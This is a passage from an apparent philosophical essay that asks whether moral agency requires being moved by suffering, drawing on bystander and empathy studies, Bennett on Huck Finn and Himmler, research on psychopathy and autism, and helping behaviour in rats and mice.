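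None of this suggests that the students were incapable of responding. Darley and Batson randomly assigned how hurried each student was, so the late students were presumably much like the others, and the figures suggest that about half of them would have helped with more time. The experiment also complicates Winch's reading of the parable. Winch thought that the Samaritan differed from the priest and the Levite in how he responded to the wounded man, while Darley and Batson imagine that the priest and the Levite were in a hurry. Both could be right, since being late may change how someone perceives a man in a doorway.

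Some of the students who stopped were unresponsive in another way. The victim told them that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest, but they insisted on taking him for coffee or telling him about the strength to be found in Christ. Darley and Batson observe that these students addressed the needs they presumed he had, and hardly adjusted their help when he said what he needed. Most studies would count them as helpers, although they barely listened to him.

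### Bystanders in a crowd

After the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour and done nothing. Later research cast doubt on the story, but the reports led Darley and his colleague Bibb Latané to study what psychologists now call the bystander effect. In their experiments, people were less likely to help when others were present, apparently because each person felt less responsible.

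A victim has more reason to care whether anyone at all will help. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 219 street-camera recordings of conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. Intervening meant making calming gestures, blocking or pulling away an aggressor, or comforting or helping a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the recordings. The rate did not differ significantly between the cities, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10 percent.

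The recordings came from city centers with many bars and restaurants, so the rate may differ elsewhere. Philpot and colleagues also counted everyone except the two original opponents as bystanders, so some of those who intervened may have been the opponents' friends. But the recordings had no sound, so the researchers could not count people who only shouted at the fighters to stop.

The results are good evidence against the idea that city life makes people indifferent to one another, but weaker evidence about any particular person who stood by. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than 4 intervened, so most people in a typical recording did nothing that the researchers counted as help. Someone who sees three others separating two fighters may be concerned and still have no reason to join in. This explanation does not apply to the third passer-by if he was alone on the path.

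### Holding feeling back

People may also stop themselves from being moved. Several studies had found that people feel less for many victims than for one. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked with Small on the donation experiment, attributed this to a limit on human feeling, which responds to individuals but does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, suspected instead that people suppress their compassion because they expect to lose something by feeling it.

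In their first experiment, 120 students saw pictures of either one child or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. Half of the students expected the researchers to ask later how much they would donate. The others felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected the question felt slightly less for eight, but this difference was not statistically significant.

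In the second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt. Students who reported that they managed their emotions well were less upset about larger groups of children than about one child, while those who reported difficulty showed no significant difference. In the third, Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to be detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. The detached students ended up less upset about eight children than about one, and the others were about equally upset in both cases. Feeling for the eight children grew little or not at all, rather than rising and then falling, which Cameron and Payne took as a sign that people had stopped it in advance.

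If they are right, a person who feels little for a crowd of victims is keeping himself from feeling, even if he doesn't notice it. His lack of feeling is not an inability, like being unable to hear a high note.

But the first experiment has not held up well. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated it online with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had told them to expect a question about donating. The replication also exposed a flaw in the design. Nearly 59 percent of the participants whose instructions did not mention a donation expected a request anyway, probably because the materials looked like a charity appeal. When the researchers grouped participants by what they had actually expected, those who expected a request felt somewhat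 more compassion than those who did not.

Slovic co-wrote the replication, so he was testing a rival to his own explanation, but the sample was about ten times larger than the original one. Hagman and colleagues repeated only the first experiment, and they say that their results do not invalidate the whole theory. The third experiment has a different weakness, because students whom Cameron and Payne told to be detached did not feel significantly less for the eight children than students told to feel freely. So it remains possible that people suppress compassion for large groups, but the evidence is thin.

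There is more evidence that people avoid the effort of empathizing. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019), participants chose repeatedly between two decks of cards with photographs of people. One deck required them to describe the person's physical features, and the other required them to try to feel what the person was feeling. Pacific Standard's *Empathy Is Too Much Work for Many of Us* gives the total as 11 studies with 1,204 participants. On average, they chose the empathy deck 35 percent of the time, according to TherapyToronto's *Study suggests people often avoid empathy because of the mental effort involved*. They avoided it even when the people in the photographs looked happy, so they can't just have been protecting themselves from sadness.

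When the researchers led participants to feel that they were good at empathizing, the avoidance disappeared. If participants were willing to empathize once they felt competent, they were presumably able to do it before. Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht later found that people avoid compassion in a similar way. Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* quotes Cameron's suggestion that compassion for one's own family may take less effort.

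These studies are the best evidence here that failing to respond can be something a person does. They differ from the case at the river in an important way, because the people in the photographs didn't need anything, and nobody wrongs a stranger by describing his hair instead of imagining his mood. But the studies do make it more plausible that the third passer-by had nothing against the drowning man and just didn't want the trouble of thinking about him.

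### Huck Finn and Himmler

He might also have walked on for what he considered a good reason. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, examines people whose principles told them not to act on sympathy, by which he means any kind of fellow feeling. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He grew up among people who never questioned slavery, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says white and despises himself for being too weak to tell the truth.

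Bennett points out that all of Huck's arguments are for giving Jim up, and that he has only a feeling on the other side. This makes Huck a puzzle for anyone who defines a moral agent as a being that can act for moral reasons, because he seems to do right without a reason he would recognize as moral. The philosopher James Montmarquet argues that Huck doesn't deserve praise, since he does not believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends the opposite view. One could argue that Jim's trust and his longing to be free were reasons to protect him, and that Huck responded to them although he would not have called them reasons. If that is right, being moved showed Huck something his principles hid from him, as the epistemic claim would lead us to expect.

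Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps as head of the SS. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had seen a thousand corpses and "remained decent fellows". He wanted them to kill without becoming heartless or so soft that they broke down. When his doctor, Felix Kersten, protested against the plan to destroy the Jews, Himmler replied that it would be a great burden for him. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a division in his mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler had human sympathies and acted against them because of his principles.

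If Bennett is right, Himmler could be moved by his victims' suffering but refused to let it guide him. But the evidence that he felt for his victims is weak. The burden he mentioned to Kersten was his own, and being sickened by corpses may be personal distress rather than compassion for the people who died. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Hannah Arendt similarly argued that Himmler taught the killers to direct their pity at themselves, for the terrible things that duty made them watch. In the same speech to the generals, Himmler said that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an antitank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished.

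Bennett also discusses Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who thought that the saved would watch the torments of the damned without pity, because it would not be fitting to love those whom God does not love. Bennett suspects that Edwards had little sympathy to overcome. A principle can override a person's sympathy, as Bennett thinks it did in Himmler, or a person may hold the principle comfortably because they lack sympathy.

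Bennett accepts that people should sometimes act against their sympathies. A mother may have to hand her sick, screaming child to a doctor although every feeling tells her to hold on to him. Principles can also help people through periods when they are tired, angry or depressed. But Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did. Owen, who fought in the First World War, described a soldier choking to death in a gas attack and called it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting. Huck never revises his principles this way, and instead decides that doing right is too much trouble and that from now on he will do whatever is handiest.

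The difficulty with this advice is that Himmler could have compared himself to the mother, since he too thought he was mastering a tender feeling for something important. One difference is that the mother overrides her feeling for the child's own sake, while Himmler did nothing for the sake of the people he killed. This difference can't be the whole answer, because Bennett thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and Allied soldiers sometimes had to harm people for the sake of others. Sympathy can give someone a reason to reconsider a principle, but they need more than sympathy to decide whether to keep it.

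### Do perpetrators see their victims as human?

Philosophers disagree about whether people who commit atrocities recognize their victims as human beings. David Livingstone Smith argues in *Less Than Human* (2011) that perpetrators have often literally believed that their victims were subhuman. They thought the victims looked human but lacked whatever makes a creature human inside. Smith thinks that most people are reluctant to kill human beings, and that believing their victims are subhuman helps them overcome this reluctance.

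Kate Manne rejects this as a general explanation in *Down Girl* (2017), a book about misogyny. She argues that people can see others as fully human and hate them for being rivals, traitors, or upstarts, which only human beings can be. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Nazis in Vienna forced Jews to scrub the streets while crowds jeered. The humiliation would have been pointless unless the crowds, like Cavell's slaveowner, knew that their victims were human, and that doctors and shopkeepers on their knees would feel ashamed.

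In later work, especially *Making Monsters* (2021), Smith replies that perpetrators see their victims as human and subhuman at once. People can't easily stop seeing a human face as human, even when they believe the person is subhuman, and the contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous. This fits the street scrubbing, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since signs that the perpetrators recognized their victims as human no longer count against it. Himmler's speech could support either side. He said he didn't care whether other nations starved "like cattle", but he also proposed kidnapping any of their children with "good blood" and raising them as Germans.

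Manne explains humiliation better. Smith's account seems better suited to killing without hatred, as when a guard sends people to their deaths much as he would clear vermin from a barn. The accounts also differ on how atrocities might be prevented. If Smith is right, changing what people believe about a group might restore their pity. On Manne's account, perpetrators may already believe that their victims are human, so a film about the victims' humanity could leave their hostility untouched. But both accounts describe people who can be moved by somebody, and many of those who jeered in Vienna must have comforted a crying child when they got home.

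### Resentment and the objective attitude

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Mason (2013) explains in *Attitudes, Reactive* that these are responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show. If a man steps on a woman's toe on a crowded bus, it may hurt just as much whether he lost his balance or did it on purpose, but she will resent him far more if he meant it. Other passengers may feel indignant on her behalf, as most people do on behalf of the drowning man.

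People withdraw resentment for two kinds of reason. Sometimes they learn that the act did not express ill will, because the man lost his balance or didn't see her foot. They still regard him as someone they could resent on another occasion. At other times they learn something about the agent. The Open University's notes on Strawson give the examples of a child and an addict. People may take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards such a person, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson says they can fight or negotiate with him, but can't quarrel or reason with him.

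The explanations of the third passer-by's conduct would lead to different reactions:

| Why he walked on | What he might say later | How others might react |
|---|---|---|
| He did not take in the danger | "I thought he was waving" | They excuse him, or blame him for not looking properly |
| He judged that something else mattered more | "My daughter was waiting for me" | They argue about his reason, and resent him if it was a poor one |
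| He kept himself from being moved | "I tried not to think about it" | They resent him |
| Nobody's suffering could move him | "Why would I stop?" | They are horrified, and then unsure whether resentment makes sense |

Strawson noticed that people can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for example to escape the strain of being involved with them. A weary nurse may start to think of a demanding patient as a problem to manage. Cameron and Payne asked for something similar when they instructed participants in their third experiment to be detached. The third passer-by could have looked at the drowning man in this way, as an unfortunate incident in the river. So when people take the objective attitude towards someone, it may reveal more about them than about what that person is capable of.

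Strawson's account also gives Manne some support. Owners who punished slaves for insolence were reacting to what they took to be ill will, a reaction that would make little sense toward cattle.

But we can't settle who is a moral agent just by describing how people react. People once put animals on trial, and people might resent a man whose brain injury has left him unable to care about anyone. Strawson would say they should stop resenting him once they understand his condition. To apply this advice, they need to know which incapacities matter, and defenders of reason and defenders of compassion disagree about that.

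### The dilemma about refusal

The third passer-by was not moved, and everyone blames him. If he could have been moved, he is not a counterexample to the claim that a moral agent must be capable of being moved, because he had that capacity and merely refused to use it. If he could not have been moved, he withheld nothing, and so he did not refuse. A defender of the claim can then deny that he was a moral agent, but she will have to stop blaming him as if he were one.

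This causes trouble for both sides. The critic cannot use ordinary callousness as a counterexample, since callous people can usually be moved. The defender cannot call the same man both terribly wicked and incapable of wickedness, though people often want to say both, as when they call a murderer a monster. The word can mean that he is worse than other wrongdoers or that he is not the kind of being that does wrong.

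A man who can't be moved now may have brought this on himself. Himmler feared that some of his men would become heartless, and Bennett is sure that many did. If a guard gradually hardens himself until he feels nothing for the prisoners, others can blame him for hardening himself, just as they can blame a drunk driver for drinking even though he could no longer steer when he crashed. This reasoning gives no grounds for blaming a man who never had the capacity to be moved.

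A better way out of the dilemma is to separate feeling, attention and readiness to act, because a person can have some of these without the others. A man who has never felt anything for anyone may still be able to see that someone is drowning and throw them a lifebuoy. Since he can refuse to help even though he can't choose to feel pity, Kant and Darwall could say that people blame him for refusing to help, provided that he understood why he ought to, so the dilemma about feeling does not arise for them.

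Gaita or Slote could answer that the problem lies in the proviso. Someone who has never been moved by another's suffering might know that people will condemn him for walking on, as a tourist may know that a gesture gives offense without knowing what it means. If that is all he understands, he can break a rule, but he cannot refuse the drowning man in the sense that a neighbor could. The dilemma therefore cannot settle the dispute over reason and compassion, because the two sides disagree about what a person must be able to do in order to refuse.

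A single failure to respond shows very little about whether a person can be moved by another's suffering. Whether he responds when something changes, such as how much time he has or how confident he feels, is more informative. Most of the people in these studies would pass that test. Darley and Batson's students who were running late resembled the students who stopped, and the participants who avoided the empathy deck stopped avoiding it when they felt good at the task. These people had the capacity to be moved, but either circumstances interfered with it or they chose not to use it.

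The evidence from ordinary people who turn away from suffering is consistent with the claim that moral agents must be able to be moved by it. But this is a weak test of the claim, because nearly all of these people could be moved. A harder test would be someone who has plenty of time and nothing to lose, yet remains unmoved even when his own child is drowning. Some people with psychopathy may come close to this.

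## Evidence from people who are not moved and animals that are

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes shallow feelings, little remorse and little concern for others. If some people with psychopathy can act for moral reasons without ever being moved by suffering, then moral agency does not require the ability to be moved. Animals that help one another raise the opposite question of whether being moved is enough to make something a moral agent.

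The psychologist Elton McNeil described a friend called Dan, who had a successful career in the media. Dan remembered noticing at his best friend's funeral in high school that he felt nothing while everybody else cried. That night he realized that he wouldn't miss his parents if they died either, and went to sleep. Denham (2011) retells the case in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* because Dan could talk about right and wrong as other people do. Perhaps he understood other people's suffering and didn't care, or perhaps, as the constitutive claim implies, nobody could fully understand suffering and remain so indifferent to it.

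### How researchers measure psychopathy

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the modern description of psychopathy in 1941. His patients were charming and dishonest, felt little guilt, and failed to plan ahead or learn from punishment. Researchers who study prisoners usually use the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor interviews the person, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. Some items concern personality, such as superficial charm, and others behavior, such as impulsiveness. Hare's threshold for psychopathy is 30 out of 40, according to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, though some European studies use a lower one. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, does not list psychopathy as a separate disorder, according to *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence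 in Criminal Cases*.

The checklist has one item for callousness and lack of empathy and another for lack of remorse. A man could score zero on both and still have a total score of 36, so a study of people with psychopathy may include people who can be moved. Many other studies give questionnaires to students or members of the public, and few of the high scorers are likely to resemble Dan.

On average, people with more psychopathic traits respond less to others' feelings. Campos, Pasion and colleagues combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups with higher psychopathy scores were 0.40 standard deviations lower in affective empathy and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy. The groups still overlap a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the more psychopathic people have more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison group.

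Other studies also find that the larger difference is in feeling. Among about 800 imprisoned men in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, those who scored higher on the personality items reported less concern for others but were no worse at taking another's perspective. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* compares questionnaires with a performance test. People with more psychopathic traits described themselves as worse at both identifying and sharing others' feelings, but on the test they identified those feelings about as well as anyone and only shared them less. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), a review of 14 studies, found that low affective empathy was more strongly associated with psychopathy than with narcissism or a tendency to manipulate people.

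*When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, from Palo Alto University, summarizes a more skeptical review of 66 studies of people assessed with Hare's checklists. Only 182 of the studies' 1,672 results, about 11 percent, were statistically significant. A high score on the checklist is therefore poor evidence that a particular man cannot feel for others. The review doesn't show that psychopathic people have normal empathy, though, because small samples often miss real differences.

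Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) found signs that some psychopathic offenders can respond when they try. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched videos of one hand caressing, hitting or pushing away another. The researchers also did similar things to the participants' own hands to find out which brain regions were active during the experiences themselves. When the offenders simply watched the videos, these regions responded less strongly than in the other men. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, the difference between the groups shrank markedly.

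People who can respond to another's suffering but usually don't are closer to refusing than to being unable, which matters for their responsibility. But a man can vividly imagine a slap on another person's hand, with the matching brain activity, and not mind that it hurts. The researchers also told the offenders when to make the effort. Outside the laboratory, the offenders would have to notice that another person is suffering and think it worth responding to, and the experiment did not test whether they could.

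### Moral rules and conventions

Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventions. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair used this distinction to test whether psychopathic people understand what makes an act morally wrong.

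Blair read short stories about people harming others or breaking conventions to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The other offenders distinguished between the two kinds of act, but the psychopathic offenders tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even if the authorities permitted it. Blair had expected them to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting someone as a mere breach of convention. He suggested that they condemned both kinds of act to show that they had learned the rules and were fit for release.

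If the psychopathic offenders were trying to make a good impression, the result shows little about what they understood. Another of Blair's findings is harder to explain this way. When he asked why the acts were wrong, the psychopathic offenders mentioned harm to the victim less often than the others did. Mentioning it would have helped them impress an interviewer, so perhaps it did not occur to them that this harm was the reason. Blair proposed that most children find another's distress unpleasant and come to dislike acts that cause it, and that psychopathic people miss this stage. This is a version of the developmental claim, though a sample of twenty people can't establish it.

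In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl changed the task so that participants could not succeed by condemning everything. They told 109 imprisoned offenders how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick these out. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders performed, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers conclude that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

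This removes much of the support for excusing psychopathic offenders on the ground that they don't know right from wrong. The new task is also easier in one respect, because participants know in advance that there are two kinds of wrong and how many of each to look for. Someone could do well by picking the acts that hurt people, simply because they have learned that society treats these as worse. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an American study that asked some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ somewhat both in their own standards and in what they take society's standards to be.

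### Moral dilemmas

Researchers have also used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway train that would otherwise kill five people. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions in the Netherlands. The psychopathic offenders were the only group whose stress hormones did not rise significantly in a separate stress test, which suggests their emotions were less reactive. But their answers did not differ significantly from the other groups'. All three groups were less willing to harm someone with their own hands than from a distance, for instance by flipping a switch.

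Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care about it. The claim that they know right from wrong goes beyond what the researchers tested, because they asked "Would you do it?" and not whether doing it was right. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, they could also have missed a sizable difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas that involved harming one person to benefit others, the psychopathic offenders were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to do the harm.

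The dilemmas are also a poor test of concern for others. There are potential victims on both sides, so neither choice shows whether a person cares about anyone's suffering. A man who would push the stranger off the bridge may be indifferent to him or may care about the five people on the track, and a man who refuses may be following a rule he doesn't care about.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants, most of whom had responded to moral dilemmas or ranked reasons for moral decisions. Psychopathy correlated with atypical answers at 0.14, explaining about 2 percent of the variation. In the unpublished studies, the correlation was close to zero. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that psychopathic people have a pronounced general moral deficit.

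Two features of this analysis complicate that conclusion. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of deficit, although many philosophers think it is sometimes right. They also combined very different samples, and among offenders the correlations ranged from −0.41 in one study to 0.59 in another, which had only ten participants. Part of the explanation may be that components of psychopathy have opposing effects, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that they predicted opposing choices in dilemmas. In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm when judging an act. These people may therefore reach ordinary verdicts while caring less about harm, the usual reason for them.

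### Cases without a familiar rule

A person who has borrowed his moral knowledge from others should do worst where he has no familiar rule to repeat. Two studies come closer to testing this. In one, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders to judge cases that included deliberate and accidental harms. The two groups judged deliberate harms alike, but the psychopathic offenders found accidental harms more acceptable. Young and colleagues suggest that the psychopathic offenders didn't appreciate what the victims went through. One could also argue that they were right, because nobody does wrong by having a blameless accident. So an unusual judgment is not necessarily a worse one, and feeling for a victim may make other people judge too harshly.

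In the second study, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits in members of the public affected judgments about frightening people more than judgments about physically hurting them. We would expect this if people with these traits relied more on learned rules, because parents constantly tell children not to hit but have fewer set phrases about frightening someone. However, the difference was only one of degree, and most participants were not clinical cases.

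Denham compares such reliance on rules to the situation of a person who sees the lines and colors in a painting but cannot see that they depict a tree. He could work out what the painting shows by measuring the shapes and looking them up in a very long book. He would often be right, but he would be inferring that there is a tree rather than seeing one. Following the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, Denham thinks that ordinary moral judgments about particular cases are like seeing the tree, and that someone must be responsive to others to make them.

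The analogy fits the man without a sense of humor, who has to wait for other people to laugh. But it also shows how much someone could do without seeing. The user of a good enough book would describe every new painting correctly, and his answers would be as useful to a museum as anyone else's. Whether such a book could exist for right and wrong matters for moral agency, but the evidence on psychopathy suggests only that existing ones work well in familiar cases.

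### Damage early and late in life

Adults with damage to the front of the brain above the eyes often have flat emotions and poor self-control, as some psychopathic people do. Cima and colleagues note that these patients still judge most moral problems as other people do. The main exception is that they are more willing to endorse harming someone directly to save others.

People whose brains suffered this damage in infancy seem to fare worse. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both lied, stole and showed little remorse, although they had grown up in stable homes. They reasoned about moral problems like young children and dwelt on avoiding punishment, whereas patients injured as adults had kept their knowledge of moral rules.

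We would expect this pattern if people learn morality through their emotions in childhood and can later do without some of those emotions. The pattern would support the developmental claim and fit a dutiful helper who was tender-hearted as a child. But early damage could also have prevented these two people from learning from rewards and punishments of any kind, so their difficulties need not have come from failing to feel for others.

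### Blame and psychopathy

American courts normally hold psychopathic offenders criminally responsible. Some philosophers and lawyers think these offenders should sometimes be eligible for the insanity defense, because they cannot reason properly about morality. Given the results so far, that is hard to justify for psychopathic people as a group, since most of them can tell that an act is wrong, at least in familiar cases, and some may be able to feel more than they usually do.

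Levy argues that psychopathic people deserve much less blame than other offenders, even if they know that they mustn't injure people. A man who has learned this only as a convention, like which fork to use, knowingly breaks a rule when he injures someone. But his act doesn't express the contempt for his victim that it would if he understood what he was doing to her. Levy adds that psychopathic people have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future. They may therefore not fully grasp what it is to be a person with a life to lead, and so what they take away when they kill someone.

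This is close to Gaita's complaint that a driver who regrets only that she broke a rule has forgotten the man she killed, but it is less convincing for many ordinary crimes. A mugger who picks people who look easy to scare, and enjoys watching them panic, knows a good deal about fear and uses it. He may lack the understanding that would make their fear a reason to stop, but it is hard to believe his act expresses no contempt for them.

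Judges seem to have a similar difficulty. In 2012, Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues gave 181 American judges an imaginary case of a psychopathic man guilty of a violent assault. Judges who also read a biological explanation of his psychopathy gave him 12.8 years on average, and the other judges gave him 13.9. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* discusses a similar trial that Fuss and colleagues ran with German judges. In that trial, judges who read a biological explanation held the offender less responsible but were more likely to commit him to a psychiatric hospital. Strawson would see this as a move towards the objective attitude.

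### Autism and Kennett's argument

Many psychopathic people also reason badly, so they are not a clear test of reason without feeling. Cleckley's patients wrecked their own lives as well as other people's. Jeanette Kennett drew on this in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002) to argue that psychopathic people lack a concern for reasons of any kind, including reasons to look after their own future, and that this is what damages their moral agency.

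Kennett supported her view by comparing psychopaths with autistic people, who at the time had a reputation for lacking empathy. Many autistic adults described having to work out explicitly what other people felt or needed, but they also described a strong wish to treat others well, and some were exceptionally conscientious. Kennett argued that if people with little empathy can be conscientious moral agents, then empathy is not necessary for moral agency. She thought moral agency depends instead on being able to be moved by the thought that something is a reason, which is close to Kant's idea of respect.

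The philosopher Elisa Aaltola replied in "Affective empathy as core moral agency" (2014) that Kennett had conflated two kinds of empathy. Autistic people may have trouble with cognitive empathy, but they can still feel for someone once they know that person is suffering. Psychopathic people show roughly the reverse pattern. Aaltola takes this comparison to suggest that affective empathy is the basis of moral agency and that reason builds on it.

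Research since the 1990s supports Aaltola's objection to the premise. In 2008, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues tested 17 adults with Asperger syndrome, then diagnosed separately from autism, and 18 adults without it. Those with Asperger syndrome were worse at identifying feelings from photographs but felt as much for the people in them. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* accordingly describes autism and psychopathy as roughly opposite in this respect.

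Some of the older findings of low empathy in autistic people may have come from alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own feelings. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about one in twenty others, but it is not part of autism. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful stimulation. In both groups, people with more alexithymia showed a weaker response in a brain region linked to sharing pain. After accounting for alexithymia, the researchers found no effect of autism on this response.

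Autistic scholars have also questioned whether the tests measure a failure only on the autistic person's side. The sociologist Damian Milton describes a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people often misread each other. For example, a man who avoids eye contact while a friend cries may be overwhelmed by her distress, but an observer may wrongly think he is cold. Researchers still disagree about how large and how mutual these misunderstandings are. Autistic people also differ greatly, so none of these findings describes all of them.

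Once its premise is corrected, Kennett's argument no longer gives an example of a moral agent who can't be moved. It still shows that someone can be a conscientious agent without being quick to read other people, which is a good reason not to make cognitive empathy a condition of agency. Aaltola's stronger conclusion doesn't follow either. Autistic people who feel for others may also care about reasons and fairness, and psychopathic people may lack both the feeling and the care, so comparing the two groups can't show which of these moral agency depends on.

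### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. They bite their tongues and break bones without noticing, and have to learn from others what is dangerous. If people could understand another's pain only by recalling their own, those born without pain should be unable to understand it in others.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain. Their general knowledge of what hurts was similar to other people's, and they recognized pain in faces about as well. But when they watched videos of painful accidents in which the victims did not cry out or grimace, they gave lower and more varied estimates of the pain than other people did, and reacted with less aversion.

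Among the people born unable to feel pain, those who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy judged the victims to be in more pain. Danziger and colleagues found no such relationship in the comparison group, who could presumably draw on their own experience of pain.

This counts against Mill's argument from analogy. It fits better with the view that people learn what pain is partly by seeing others wince and trying to comfort them. It also gives some support to the epistemic claim, since concern for others seems to have helped these people notice pain they could not recall from experience. But they have been moved before, and they know fear, grief and nausea. Their case shows that someone can be moved by a kind of suffering he has never had, but not whether someone who had never suffered at all could be moved by anything.

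### Animals that help

If being moved were sufficient for moral agency, some animals would probably be moral agents. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) begins with a 1964 experiment in which Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris trained rhesus monkeys to operate a device that gave them food. They then changed the device so that it also gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Most of the monkeys stopped using it to get food. One went without eating for five days and another for twelve.

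In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put rats one at a time in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube, whose door opened only from the outside. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door. Only 5 of 40 did so when the tube was empty or held a toy. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats typically opened both and left some of the chocolate for their companion.

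The simplest rival explanation is that the rats wanted company. Bartal and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate area, and the free rats went on opening it. But these rats had already learned to open the door when doing so brought the two rats together. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues found that rats rarely learned to open the door if, from the start, it released the trapped rat into a separate area. This suggests that a wish for contact explains at least some of the original result.

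Another possibility is that the rats freed their trapped companions to relieve their own discomfort. When Bartal and colleagues later gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety, the rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly stopped freeing their companions. So the rats' own distress probably plays a part in helping. That is compatible with concern for the companion, since people are also distressed when someone they care about is in trouble, but it is equally compatible with a rat caring only about its own comfort. Batson tested whether people still helped when they could easily leave, and distinguishing the two motives in rats would take a similar test.

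Rats also show something like human partiality. In another study by the same group, rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of a strain they had never lived with. White rats raised from birth among black-and-white ones helped rats of that strain but not of their own. The rats were therefore responding to the kind of rat they had grown up with rather than recognizing their own kind.

Mice respond to a companion in trouble even when it gives no sign of distress. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wenjian Sun and colleagues put mice together with a companion that was unconscious from an anesthetic. The mice sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled on its tongue, which opened its airway. Companions that received this attention recovered sooner. When the researchers had placed a small object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse usually removed it. Mice did more for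 familiar mice than for strangers, and they stopped when the unconscious mouse woke.

An unconscious mouse feels no distress, so the helpers can't simply have been catching its feelings. Curiosity about something strange may explain the sniffing, but it doesn't easily explain why mice worked harder on those they knew. They might have wanted a responsive companion back, or have been following an inherited routine, such as clearing the airway, with no idea that they were helping. The study is good evidence that mice respond to another's danger, but it only weakly supports any particular explanation of why they do.

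### Rowlands's moral subjects

Even if some animals do help out of concern, most people wouldn't blame a rat that left its cagemate in the tube or the monkeys that went on eating. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands defines a moral subject as a being that at least sometimes acts for moral reasons. A moral agent is also responsible for what it does. Rowlands thinks that some animals are moral subjects but probably not moral agents.

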